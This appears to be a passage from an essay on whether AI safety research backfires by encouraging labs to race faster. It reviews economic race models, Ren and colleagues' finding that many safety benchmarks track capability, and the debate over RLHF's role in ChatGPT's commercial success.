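When the lab becomes twice as skilled at safety, it uses the whole gain to go faster. The public is safer only if something else, such as a chip shortage or a law, limits the lab's speed. In the last case, the lab thinks it is running a 10% risk when the actual risk is 20%, which is a form of safety-washing in which the lab deceives itself.

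The gain and loss cancel exactly only because the lab values speed logarithmically. If it valued speed at √*s*, so that going faster stayed attractive for longer, doubling its skill from 100 to 200 would raise the risk from 25% to 50%. If it valued speed at −1/*s*, so that the appeal of going faster wore off quickly, the same doubling would lower the risk from about 3.2% to 2.2%. A lab in a race probably values extra speed highly, because a slight lead over a rival can be worth a lot.

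In this example, making the lab bear more of the harm reduces risk more than making it more skilled. If the lab lost 20 units in a disaster instead of 10, it would accept a risk of only 5% at any level of skill.

### Skimping on precautions

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is about something slightly different. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus precautions, wins, and the chance that its AI is safe equals its level of precautions.

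The teams also have a level of "enmity", *e*. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. If no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself, each settles on precautions of *μ*/(*en*), or on full precautions if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster is then

1 − *μ*/(*en*).

When *μ* and *e* both equal 1, two teams have a 50% chance of ending in disaster and five teams have an 80% chance. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero. Letting the two teams learn how capable they are raises it from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows it has a close rival, has a stronger reason to cut corners.

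Armstrong and colleagues did not include better safety techniques in their model, but they are easy to add. Suppose a new technique halves how far precautions set a team back. Mathematically, this is the same as doubling *μ*, so the risk falls from 80% to 60% with five teams, and from 50% to zero with two. Better safety work is clearly good in this model, because the teams choose how careful to be but not how powerful an AI to build, so they can't use the gain to build something more dangerous.

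### When safety gains backfire

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe modelled two rival states developing a risky military technology. In each round, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology safely.

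In one of their numerical examples, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. The weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. What the states do depends on the risk of the most powerful version:

- Above about 20%, both states wait. If the one behind catches up, they deploy only the weaker version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys the weaker version and its rival waits. If the rival catches up, both deploy the most powerful version.
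- Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they can.

If researchers cut the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16%, both states stop holding back, and with the example's other settings the overall chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. Researchers would have to cut the risk of each deployment almost to 5% to bring the overall figure down to about 5%. These are the safest outcomes the model allows, since Stafford and colleagues assumed that the states would settle on the least dangerous equilibrium.

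A safety improvement can backfire in this way only if the racers are not already deploying the riskiest version. If they are, they can't become less cautious, so making the technology safer reduces the risk. Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between rivals who don't dislike each other much. For the same reason, small improvements are more dangerous than large ones. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a technique until it reduces the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version of the technology safer so that states will choose it instead.

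AI labs compete fiercely and usually release their best models quickly, so on this account most safety improvements should help. The exceptions are models that a lab is holding back, as Anthropic did with Mythos, because a better safeguard can lead the lab to release them. Labs' safety frameworks allow this by design, since they permit the release of a dangerous model once certain protections are in place. This increases the danger if the release adds more risk than the protections remove.

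### Two recent models of AI companies

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has estimated how much of a safety gain competing labs would offset by taking more risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and making AI more capable. In the starting scenario, each lab puts half its computing power into capabilities, and the chance of catastrophe during the period of fastest progress is 75%. Gan took that probability from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and calls the calibration illustrative.

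If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But each lab would have less danger to avoid by waiting, so it would raise its capabilities share from 50% to 61%, and the risk would fall only to 66%. This increase in risk-taking cancels about a quarter of the gain, and up to 34% for larger improvements in safety research.

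The limited supply of chips reduces the damage here too. If safety research becomes twice as productive, the labs put every chip not reserved for safety into capabilities. They can't go any faster after that, so the share of the safety gain they lose by taking more risk falls to about 29%.

Gan also found that when safety research becomes a quarter less productive, the labs race faster, because slowing down then adds too little safety to be worthwhile, and the risk rises to 89%. So the model does not support the conclusion that labs would slow down if researchers stopped improving safety.

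Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reached a more hopeful result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two firms whose capabilities can exceed a safety threshold. The threshold rises steadily as research improves. The firms face no risk at or below it, but above it a disaster could end both firms' profits.

Faster progress on safety makes the firms more willing to keep pace with the threshold, because they give up less growth by doing so. But reducing the danger of being above the threshold makes racing more attractive. Suppose the disaster rate above the threshold is constant, and a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2 while its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, lasting restraint is impossible when the disaster rate is below 0.5, and the firms won't simply race when it is above 1. If safety advances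 at 90% of top speed, these limits drop to 0.1 and 0.2. At a disaster rate of 0.4, speeding up safety research from 50% to 90% of top speed therefore moves the firms from racing to restraint, but then cutting the disaster rate to 0.05 would start them racing again.

The two models give different results for faster safety research because only Fudenberg and Koh assume that there is a safe speed. If a safe speed exists, research that raises it encourages restraint. In Gan's model, every speed carries some danger, and better research leaves less reason to wait. Nobody knows whether there is a safe speed for AI companies, but people who think one exists have more reason to welcome safety research.

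*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) found that subsidising a competitor that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually makes everybody safer, but subsidising one that takes it only somewhat more seriously often makes everybody less safe. Donors and investors who backed Anthropic because of its caution would therefore need to know how much more careful it is than its rivals, not just that it is the most careful.

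These are all mathematical models, and real people may behave differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they could develop AI safely or unsafely, and falling behind led them to develop it unsafely. If people respond more to their position in the race than to the level of danger, making AI safer would change their behaviour less than the models predict. But a game is weak evidence about companies with billions of dollars at stake.

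### Safety scores that rise with capability

A lab could overestimate its own skill, the worst mistake in the toy example, if it relied on tests that measure the wrong thing. In 2024 Ren and colleagues checked whether popular safety benchmarks had this fault. They used a standard statistical method to combine 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then compared each model's rank on capability with its rank on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

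In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
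| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks meant to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. So a test such as TruthfulQA measured general ability about as well as the tests designed to measure it. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely tracked capability. A lab could improve its scores on these by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research.

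Two common and only slightly different ways of measuring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had very different correlations with accuracy itself, 95.5% and 20.1%. Ren and colleagues also criticised Google DeepMind for reporting one part of a bias test as a safety result. That part had a correlation of 76.8% with capability, and the test's creators had included it only for comparison.

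A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer for many purposes, whatever caused the improvement. Some of the tests were not designed to grade a model's safety. QuALITY, for example, is a reading test that researchers use in experiments on supervising AI systems. The models in the study are now old, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

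The negative correlations are the most worrying. More capable models did better on TruthfulQA but also knew more that could help someone build a weapon. A lab that sped up because it took higher TruthfulQA scores as proof of growing safety skill would be doing so just as its models were becoming more dangerous. Ren and colleagues did not study whether any lab has made a release decision this way.

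### The dispute over human feedback

Training from human feedback may be the most important real case of a safety technique speeding up the race. Remmelt Ellen blames it for making language models fit to sell. Eight weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his part in devising the method. (RLHF stands for "reinforcement learning from human feedback".)

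He saw it as a first step towards harder problems. Some more ambitious proposals, in which AI systems help people judge work too difficult for them to check alone, use much of the same technique. Researchers also needed a working version of the simple method before they could study how it fails.

Christiano doubted that human feedback had mattered much commercially. He thought a company could get nearly the same results by training a model to imitate good answers, and that others would have adopted human feedback anyway once it became valuable. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was there, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He also disliked the idea of slowing AI down by keeping it unhelpful, which he compared to opposing a better tax code so that people keep hating taxes.

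One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was astonished by this. The commenter thought human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less popular GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft that brought about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't realised how good language models already were.

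The commenters tried to settle the matter with two comparisons. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 to imitate highly rated answers and the next with human feedback, and Christiano thought the second was only modestly better. But OpenAI may also have changed the training data. The other comparison involved Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in February 2023 that the first commenter called it economically unviable. It had apparently been built without human feedback, though this was a guess. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it poorly, since earlier models without human feedback had not shown some of the same faults.

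Christiano and the commenter disagreed less than it first seemed. The commenter put total yearly investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of only 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and the commenter estimated eight to sixteen weeks. Both estimates cover the whole product, so the effect of human feedback alone would be smaller.

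Another reader argued that if somebody else would have developed the method anyway, then Christiano's work had done no good either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters. This is a fair reply, but it applies to the harm too, because if his work gave safety researchers an earlier start, it may also have given the companies one.

It also matters which risks the technique reduced. Human feedback made chatbots less likely to give the offensive or useless answers that had embarrassed companies releasing earlier ones. The main danger of a faster race is that somebody will lose control of a much more powerful model, and Christiano himself expected simple versions of the method to run into difficulties with such models. If a technique solves the problem holding back sales but not the catastrophic one, labs go faster with no extra protection against catastrophe. His case therefore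 depends much more on the later research that human feedback made possible than on its improvements to ChatGPT.
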